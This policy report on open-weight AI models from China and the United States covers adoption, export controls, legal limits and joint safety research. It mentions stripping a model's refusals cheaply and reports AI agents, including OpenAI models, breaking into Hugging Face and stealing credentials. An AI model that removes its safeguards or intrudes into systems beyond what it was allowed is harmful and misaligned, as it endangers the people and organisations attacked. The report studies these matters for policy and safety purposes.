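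Poor countries are adopting AI more slowly even without restrictions. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimated that 22.9% of people in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the first half of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the figures for people of working age were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points during a year in which Chinese developers published many free, capable models, so a shortage of weights is evidently not the main thing holding poor countries back. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes the lag to weak electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills and management, and controls on weights would not change any of these.

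People who build on open models are the most likely to slow down. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 opinion column in The Straits Times, warns that a Chinese halt could be worse for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for the Chinese AI industry. The World Bank advises poor countries to adapt small, cheap models to local languages and needs, and leave frontier models to others. A team in Kampala that has adapted a small Qwen model to Luganda could keep improving it for years after a halt. But each new generation of small models does more on the same hardware, and the team would have to get the next one from Google or another American company, or do without.

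## What happens to open-source developers in each country?

Chinese laboratories publish weights because it wins them users, staff and investors they could not easily reach otherwise. An export control would change their behaviour most if it removed those rewards. American companies that build on Chinese models would lose a cheap supplier, though the few that have described their position to Congress could mostly replace it within months.

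### Why Chinese laboratories publish

Moonshot switched from closed to open weights in 2025. That January, it offered its Kimi K1.5 model only as a hosted service. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 the same day and got nearly all the attention. By June, the Kimi app had fallen from third to seventh place among Chinese AI apps. Moonshot published the weights of its next main model, Kimi K2, in July and has kept publishing weights since. A year later, demand for Kimi K3 had helped raise Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) to a reported $300 million, according to TechRepublic.

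Releasing models openly also helps companies hire. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that a closed model gives its owner only a temporary lead, and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its staff.

A third reason is the shortage of chips. A company that publishes a model can keep its own chips for training while foreign hosts buy the hardware and serve the customers. Outside developers also find faults in the model and write software that runs it faster, at no cost to the company. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that this open ecosystem lets China work close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power.

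Large companies can also afford to give models away because they sell something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that people who use its Qwen models may bring business to Chinese cloud services. Start-ups have no such second business, and Stanford HAI's brief on Chinese models says it is uncertain whether the various commercial strategies are viable in the long term. Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House wrote in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, which state funds and subsidised computing help to cover. If so, Beijing could end many open releases by withdrawing that support, without any export rule.

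Several companies were already keeping their best models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its strongest models of 2025, only as hosted services, and published smaller ones. ByteDance did the same with its main Doubao models. Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 but kept its successor, ERNIE 5.0, closed. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the three companies it names as taking part in the 2026 talks, all have both closed and open models. A ban on publishing top models would therefore hurt Alibaba and ByteDance less than Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose reputations rest on open releases.

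### How controls would change the incentives

Chinese companies told regulators in the summer of 2026 that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder for them to compete abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechRepublic. Officials were then considering stopping foreigners from downloading the most advanced weights while leaving online access open. The October draft was much milder, so the companies may have persuaded the regulators.

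A developer loses little by filing for an automatic licence. It can still publish its weights and get the same attention, recruits and free hosting as before. The main drawback is uncertainty, because a foreign company choosing a base model for several years has to consider that the next version may not be available. In July, Gradient Flow advised developers to keep a backup provider and avoid products that work with only one family of models.

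A delay between launching the service and publishing the weights would matter more. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3 for the eleven days before it published the weights. Suppose it had waited ninety days, and suppose publication costs it a quarter of its sales because customers move to cheaper hosts:

- revenue per day: $300 million ÷ 365 ≈ $0.82 million
- sales protected per day: $0.82 million × 0.25 ≈ $0.21 million
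- sales protected by 79 extra days: about $16 million, or 5% of a year's revenue

Moonshot could not have collected all of that, because it ran out of computing capacity within three days. The delay would also have made the published model less impressive. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 111 fewer days at release than Amazon's Ergo did, so a longer delay than that would have put it further behind than the American model.

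On paper, an ordinary licence would probably take less time than that. Chinese regulations give the ministry 30 working days for the letter of intent and 15 more to decide on the licence, or 63 calendar days in total. But officials took much longer than 63 days with some magnet licences in 2025. The procedure is also designed for exports with a foreign buyer and a signed contract. A public upload has neither, so Beijing would have to write a new procedure before it could review open releases case by case.

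Other measures discussed in June could harm start-ups more than a licence would. Potkin's sources said officials had raised the possibility of restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as offences under the national security law. Funding restrictions could weaken one of the main rewards of an open release, which is attracting investors. Engineers who risk prosecution over a leak may also become more cautious about publishing technical reports and training code alongside the weights.

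### How far American companies depend on Chinese models

The two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the homeland security committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published their report on 20 November 2026. It is the most detailed public account of how American companies use Chinese weights. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that investigators wrote to companies in April and also examined whether American developers offered a good enough alternative. They looked closely at three companies:

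| Company | What it does with Chinese models | What the investigators learned about switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Runs customised Qwen models on American servers; one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | No estimate reported |
| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Up to six months for one model inside a larger system; almost immediately for most others |
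| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | Built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base | No estimate reported |

These details come from IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so trade figures and company accounts would miss most of this use of Chinese models. Customers may not know about it either, since Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only when an outside developer identified the model.

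The chairmen compared the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that a model is harder to trace, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. A carrier had to send crews to its towers, while DoorDash expects to replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so they can't show how common the harder cases are. Also, if China halted exports, Airbnb would keep a working copy and lose only upgrades.

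### What open models save

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared prices and test scores on OpenRouter in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). Open models typically reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to use, but handled only about a fifth of the traffic. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and at least as good.

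This is an upper estimate of what test scores alone would justify. It leaves out the effort of switching, and a model with the same score may be less reliable on a particular company's tasks. It also covers all open models, so it doesn't measure what Americans would lose if only the Chinese ones disappeared.

The prices of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 give an idea of the scale for one company. A firm that summarises 250,000 calls a day, as Airbnb does, would process 1 billion input tokens and 125 million output tokens a day if each call took 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

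- Kimi, at $2 and $10 per million: $2,000 + $1,250 = $3,250 a day
- Opus, at twice the price: $6,500 a day
- difference over a year: about $1.2 million

A smaller Qwen model on the firm's own servers would cost less than either. Airbnb could easily afford this bill, but a start-up whose business is selling call summaries might not be able to, because running the model may be its largest cost. This explains why start-ups have opposed restrictions so strongly.

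### American proposals to bar Chinese models

The dispute over a ban began in July 2026, soon after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of secretly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable on an industrial scale. Bessent said officials had found traces of American models in Chinese ones and did not rule out sanctions. Outside researchers doubted that distilling Fable could explain Kimi K3, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026). Apart from three days in June, Fable had been available only since 1 July, fifteen days before Moonshot launched its model. Moonshot may still have distilled earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

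Nearly 200 American start-ups and other organisations, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to President Trump on 22 July to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight AI models. They argued that a ban would make American start-ups less competitive and would not stop Chinese models from spreading in other markets. They also warned that it would hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would fail at once.

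Two days later Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed a public letter against "premature restrictions" on open models (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and start-ups want cheap inputs. China's Ministry of Commerce cited the start-ups' letter in its protest against American threats of sanctions, which probably did not help the start-ups in Washington.

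The House chairmen made twelve recommendations, none of them a general ban. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Other proposals include a standard for tracing where models come from and regular evaluations of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

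The rule on contract work could reach far beyond the government. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers may drop the Chinese model for both rather than maintain two versions. In the 1990s, American companies sold weaker encryption at home for the same reason. The administration was also considering requiring companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing as much as a ban would.

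### The state of American alternatives

A company that gives up Chinese models can choose among several American ones, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines, and smaller models from OpenAI and Google. House investigators found that the top American open model was tenth in the latest independent ranking they had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo, now the strongest American open model, eleven days after their report.

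The American companies that have published models most successfully earn money from something else. Nvidia's models help it sell chips, as Alibaba's help it sell cloud services, and Amazon rents out the computers that run Ergo. Companies that make their money by selling access to their models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have much less reason to publish their best ones. Meta's position has become less certain. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that new safety concerns meant the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

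The US government has mostly offered encouragement so far. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models, and the following month the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to develop fully open models for science. By September 2026 Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairmen want the government to go further by giving open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and having federal agencies buy their models. A guaranteed buyer might help a company like Thinking Machines more than computing access would, since a developer earns nothing directly from most downloads.

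### The law on publication and free speech

An American limit on open releases would have to overcome two legal protections. The first is the export regulations' exemption for published technology, which covers anything its owner posts on a public website without restricting who may pass it on. The Commerce Department wrote this exemption and can change it. In 2020 it added an exception for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, and those files have been subject to export control since then, even when they are on the open internet. Commerce could write a similar exception for weights above a certain capability.

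The second protection is the First Amendment, which Commerce can't change. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but officials told him he needed a licence. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999. It found that programmers express ideas to one another in source code, and that the licence requirement, which put few limits on officials' discretion, was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

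Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. People write and read source code, but an optimisation process produces weights, and nobody can read an argument in them. A judge could easily decide that a rule on weights regulates a working machine rather than speech. The developer's best argument would be about procedure. Under the method Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026, officials could stop a release by private letter, with no published standard or deadline. The court objected to something similar in Bernstein's case. A published threshold with a time limit for decisions would be easier for the government to defend.

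A US ban on importing Chinese weights would face different obstacles. Since 1988, the main law giving the president emergency economic powers has barred him from using those powers to restrict trade in "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether weights count as informational materials, but a president who banned them under the same law could expect the same challenge.

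That limit does not bind Congress, which passed its own law on TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, largely because the app could send user data to China. This reasoning would apply much better to DeepSeek's app than to a Qwen model on Airbnb's American servers. The House investigators accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. To restrict such a model, Congress would therefore have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden flaws in the code that the model writes. The government has the most freedom over its own purchases, which may be why the chairmen concentrated on federal contracts.

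### Two earlier shocks to shared projects

American restrictions have twice disrupted projects that programmers in many countries share. In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss code, began restricting accounts in Crimea, Iran and Syria to comply with American sanctions. Users there could still use public projects but lost access to private projects and paid services, some without a chance to download their work first. GitHub judged location partly by internet address, so it also restricted some people who had only travelled through a sanctioned place.

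Developers lost less code than this suggests, because the software behind GitHub gives every participant a full copy of a project. They did lose a shared workplace, including their private discussions and their standing with possible employers. GitHub applied to the Treasury for a licence and restored full service to Iran in January 2021, about eighteen months after the blocks. Chinese developers also noticed the risk, and in 2020 the Chinese government chose a domestic site, Gitee, as the basis for a national alternative.

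Hugging Face, an American company, plays a similar role for weights. If the US government forbade it to host Chinese models, users could get them from ModelScope, a site that Alibaba set up in 2022. Chinese developers already rely on ModelScope because China has blocked direct access to Hugging Face since 2023. People outside China would mainly lose a single place to find and compare models from both countries.

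The second shock came in October 2024, when the maintainers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen Russians from the list of people responsible for particular parts of its code. Linux is the operating system on most of the world's servers. The first notice cited only "various compliance requirements", and Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, refused to reverse the decision. A senior developer later explained that the rule applied to people working for companies under American sanctions, or for firms those companies controlled. The Russians' code stayed in the kernel, and others took over maintaining it. Russia's digital ministry talked of building an alternative community, but Russian companies still base their versions of Linux on the common kernel.

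Huawei's engineers have kept their roles in open-source projects, although the company has been on the Commerce Department's export blacklist since 2019. The blacklist restricts what Americans may send to Huawei but exempts published code. Z.ai is also on the blacklist, and Americans can still download its models and fix the software that runs them. Treasury sanctions are broader and forbid most dealings with a company, including cooperation that export rules allow. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, its engineers could lose their roles in projects such as vLLM, and American companies might have to ask their lawyers whether they could still send it a bug report.

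A shared project like Linux can survive losing some of its thousands of contributors because others can do their work. A model is more vulnerable because one company trains the base model, and the changes users make to their copies don't feed back into the next version. For example, if Moonshot stopped publishing, volunteers could not train Kimi K4.

### Would one side's withdrawal revive the other's open models?

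Some people expect American developers to fill the gap if Chinese releases stopped, and there is a good commercial argument for this. Airbnb would still want a model it can run and customise on servers of its choice, and Amazon and Nvidia, which already have reasons to publish, could supply one. A similar shift happened in the other direction in 2025. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers that spring, and by late July Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads.

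But American companies published more when Chinese competition was strong. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August it published GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. If Beijing ended that competition, OpenAI would have less reason to release more open models. Congress might also lose interest in paying for American ones, since the chairmen's main argument for them is the popularity of Chinese open models.

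Others expect both countries to restrict open models because both fear the same capabilities. Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, who thought China might conclude, like the United States, that models with skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, presented the Chinese talks that summer as mirroring the order against Anthropic. According to Potkin's sources, Chinese officials also worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

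The record since then fits this prediction poorly. Beijing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, the House investigators cited an estimate that a user could spend about $4,400 to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. If a model this capable did not lead Beijing to stop open releases, the trigger has to be something worse, perhaps a serious attack on Chinese targets with a Chinese model.

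The two predictions are compatible if the effect of a withdrawal depends on the reason for it. If Beijing stopped releases to gain leverage in a trade dispute, American companies would have no new safety reason to stop publishing weights, and their open models would probably gain most of the customers that the Chinese ones lost. If Beijing stopped releases after a damaging attack, Washington would be under pressure to hold back American weights of the same ability, and developers in both countries would be left with smaller open models. An American withdrawal would change much less, because Chinese laboratories already publish most of the strongest open models and could hardly become more open.

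## What happens to safety research across the divide?

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings and to test whether its safeguards survive further training. They can do most other safety tests through hosted access. If both powers stopped publishing weights, outsiders could still test how the newest models behave but could study the internal workings of only older ones. Political pressure on researchers may matter as much as export rules on weights, since the share of American and Chinese scientists' papers written together was already falling before either government restricted weights.

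### What researchers need the weights for

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a CSET study, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. It compared these with 137 papers that used closed models. Researchers in the closed-model papers did almost nothing but prompt the models, meaning they sent input and studied the output. The analysts had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and they found eight.

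Of the 258 papers, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internal workings. The analysts had left out papers that only prompted open models, so these figures show how researchers use weights but not how much research on open models needs them. Much of this use bears on safety. In one study, small edits to a single layer of a model led it to give harmful answers about biotechnology and finance. In another, researchers used their knowledge of a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time.

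| Safety work | What the researcher does | Is hosted access enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Sets tasks and scores the answers | Usually, if the provider's filters let the tasks through |
| Testing whether safeguards survive retraining | Fine-tunes the model and tests it again | Partly; some providers sell limited fine-tuning but reveal little about the process |
| Interpretability | Reads and alters activity inside the model | Rarely |
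| Finding attacks from the inside | Calculates which inputs will mislead the model | No |
| Repeating an earlier experiment | Runs the same version again | Only until the developer retires that version |

Developers of closed models could offer deeper access than they do. Miller and colleagues attribute the limits on access to worries about intellectual property, competition and revenue. A government that restricted weights could therefore reduce the effect on research by getting its developers to give outside researchers more access to their models' internals.

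Old weights also stay useful for years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and 49 of the 258 papers used it. Most of the models in the sample had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few accelerators. If new releases halted, universities could still develop better ways to look inside models, but the halt would hold back research on behaviour that only stronger models show, such as carrying out a long attack on a computer network.

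### How much of this research uses Chinese models

Chinese models played a small part in the CSET sample, where only 17 of the 258 papers used Alibaba's Qwen. But the sample ends in 2024, and researchers have changed models since. Dunivin treats papers that compare several model families as a rough stand-in for basic AI research. About 29,000 such papers appeared in the first half of 2026, and 87% of them included at least one open-weight family. Qwen appeared almost as often as OpenAI's GPT models. Meta's Llama appeared in 41%, down from 59% in 2024. DeepSeek appeared in 26%. Kimi appeared in under 5%, perhaps because few university laboratories can run a model as large as Kimi K3.

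Dunivin counted all research that uses language models, and safety research is a small part of that. A paper that compares ten models would often still work without one of them. But safety researchers use the same tools as other researchers, so Qwen is probably common in their work too. Chinese and American researchers also use each other's models. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes a WIRED magazine analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Qwen featured in more than 60 by American authors.

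China is the second-largest producer of safety research. ETO, a data project at CSET, counted 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with one at a Chinese organisation. The Chinese number grew more than five times as fast as the American one. Tsinghua University ranked second, behind Carnegie Mellon. Including articles in Chinese would raise China's total, but ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that Chinese organisations may be less prominent in safety research than in other AI research.

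If Chinese labs stopped releasing model weights, researchers elsewhere could still use Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT-OSS to work on general methods. But they would need Qwen's own weights to find out whether a new Qwen model has a hidden flaw, and companies outside China would still be using Qwen through its hosted service.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch and the publication of its weights. They published their findings, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

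The institutes used two tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models reached it on 20 flaws on average.

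The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do against well-guarded companies.

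Hosted access limited what the institutes could learn about Kimi K3. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how it was hosted, and they estimated its overall ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models. The institutes tested the American models with the providers' safeguards switched off, which only the developers can arrange. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so leaving them on probably made little difference, but it would matter with a rival's model that refused.

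Anyone who tests a model through a hosted service sends their questions to the developer. That is no problem for a public benchmark, but a government may not want a rival's company to see its private tests for, say, knowledge of biological weapons. A government that has the weights can run those tests on its own machines.

China's draft list does not restrict hosted access, so CAISI could repeat the July test on a model whose weights Moonshot never published. Chinese evaluators have less access, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, lists CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab among the most promising Chinese partners for such work. American restrictions on hosted access can also hinder testing by allies. The June 2026 order covered every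 foreign person, so under its terms Anthropic would have needed a licence before the British institute could test Claude Fable 5.

### How Hugging Face investigated an attack on itself

Also in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset let the attackers run code on one of its machines. They then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's record of the attack held more than 17,000 events, far too many for its staff to read quickly.

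The investigators first sent the record to leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which kept the attack data inside the company. With it they reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours rather than the days they would have expected.

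Hugging Face, an American company, had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack, but did not know at that point whose model was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI, also American, announced that two of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken in, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*.

Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run on its own machines, and it did not report whether an American open model would have worked. But UK AISI and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as the open model with the strongest hacking skills that June, so any American substitute would probably have been weaker at hacking, which is closely related to Hugging Face's task.

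After an export halt, Hugging Face would have had only its existing model to defend against the next generation of attackers. Providers could close part of this gap by approving incident responders in advance, much as Anthropic approves organisations for Claude Mythos. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before they are attacked.

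### Rules that apply to people

Researchers can share controlled knowledge without transferring a file. Under the American deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. The same regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret. The exemption covers the results of the research but generally not its inputs, unless those also came from earlier open research.

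A Chinese doctoral student at an American university could meet the rule in three ways:

- She fine-tunes a published Qwen model. The weights are public, so she needs no licence.
- She invents a method for spotting when a model is deceiving its user, and publishes it. The exemption for fundamental research covers her method.
- A company lends her laboratory an unpublished model under a secrecy agreement. The exemption does not cover the borrowed weights. If the Commerce Department has put them under control, the university needs a licence before she may open the files, unless she is a permanent resident.

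The department currently has no standing control on weights, so she would face the third problem only if it sent the company a letter like the one in June, which at first covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A university that received a model covered by such a letter might find it simplest to leave her off the project. Safety research on closed models would then lose people the rule was never aimed at.

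China's draft list would restrict researchers less. Under its automatic licence for joint research, a team at Tsinghua that wanted to run an unpublished model on a partner's computers in Singapore would only need to file before going ahead, unless the model had been trained on core data. But if Beijing adopted the idea of prosecuting leaks of AI technology, some researchers might be too afraid to file. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading Chinese AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

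### What political pressure has done to joint research

The best evidence on how scientists respond to such pressure comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It aimed to catch economic spies, but many of its university cases concerned scientists accused of not disclosing Chinese funding or posts. The National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research, began their own investigations in 2018.

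*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared scientists who had worked with Chinese partners before the investigations with those who had worked with partners in other countries. Both groups did international research, so a general change in science should have affected them alike. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, especially when the study accounted for the impact of their papers. The pandemic makes the results for 2020 and 2021 harder to interpret, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries.

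*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative moved away from American co-authors afterwards, and the average quality of their papers fell. Fear seems to be part of the explanation. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 65% worried about working with China. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

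Broader counts of joint papers show the same shift. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) analysed more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies. It found that Americans took part in about a quarter of China's international collaborations, down from over half ten years earlier (Kan and Meghjani, *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*). ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the turning point in 2019, though the United States remains China's largest single partner.

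Some of this decline reflects China's growth, because a country that publishes more at home needs foreign partners for a smaller share of its work. According to figures in Scientific American, about 110,000 Chinese papers, or 26.6% of the total, had a foreign co-author in 2018. By 2023 the share had fallen by about seven points, but China's output had nearly doubled to 759,000 papers, so the number of joint papers had risen to more than 140,000. Growth alone does not explain why the share written with American co-authors fell more than the share written with co-authors from any other country.

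Collaboration in AI research has followed a similar path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, then entered a period they call "strategic bifurcation". About 3% of the NeurIPS papers in WIRED's analysis had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

Joint work on AI safety held up better, at least at first. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and kept that position throughout the China Initiative. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, and the data end in 2022, just before governments began to treat AI models as strategic goods.

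Less joint work could weaken research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* draws on more than 5 million papers by over 350,000 AI scientists. It compares joint papers with similar papers from only one of the two countries and finds that the joint papers had more impact. This comparison cannot rule out that they had more impact because the best researchers are the most likely to find partners abroad.

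### Which safety topics rivals can share

Governments have reason to be wary of joint safety research because some of it also makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers of working with a rival: the research might advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

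They judged two kinds of work least dangerous. One is verification, or checking a claim that a developer has already made, such as how much compute it used to train a model. Confirming a known fact rarely creates a new ability. Inspectors might still learn how a data centre is protected. For this risk, the paper points to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might also hide a flaw in the checking tool so that it could cheat later. Building the tool in public and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk.

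Rivals can also write shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. These could include a common definition of an AI incident and standards for storing weights securely. A storage standard would be particularly useful under mutual restriction, because export rules do little to stop theft. The two sides could agree on how an outsider checks that a laboratory protects its weights, without either side describing its own defences.

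Sharing infrastructure is harder because computers and software used for safety research can also be used for other AI research. Joint evaluations are harder too, since tests for chemical or biological weapons risks may show a rival what the testers' own government knows. Britain and the United States could test Kimi K3 together because they are allies. A joint American and Chinese test would probably have to leave out the most dangerous subjects.

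These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, most of them at Western institutions, and nobody has tested them in practice. But there is an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each country was safer if the other's weapons had them.

The United States and China have held few official talks on AI, and much of their discussion of safety has taken place through unofficial contacts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, lists twelve rounds of dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua since 2019, which produced a joint glossary of AI terms. Leading scientists from both countries have also met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Private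 foundations fund the Brookings dialogue, which helps explain why it outlived two changes of American president. The essay concedes that the results rarely reach policymakers.

None of the safer topics requires anyone to send weights abroad, so export rules would leave them mostly untouched. But a researcher in Beijing and another in Boston can now download the same Qwen model and check each other's findings without meeting, signing an agreement or asking permission, and the rules would end that.

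### Does restricting weights reduce misuse?

Some people who value safety research would still restrict weights, because published models also help criminals. AISI counts safety research among the benefits of open models, but points out that users can remove a model's safeguards after release. A company can fix a weakness for every user at once in a model it hosts, but not in copies people have already downloaded. House investigators cited an estimate that removing most of the refusals from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would cost under $5,000, which suggests that a small criminal group could afford it.

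Safeguards might become harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, though they could still use such information if a user supplied it. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, which overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

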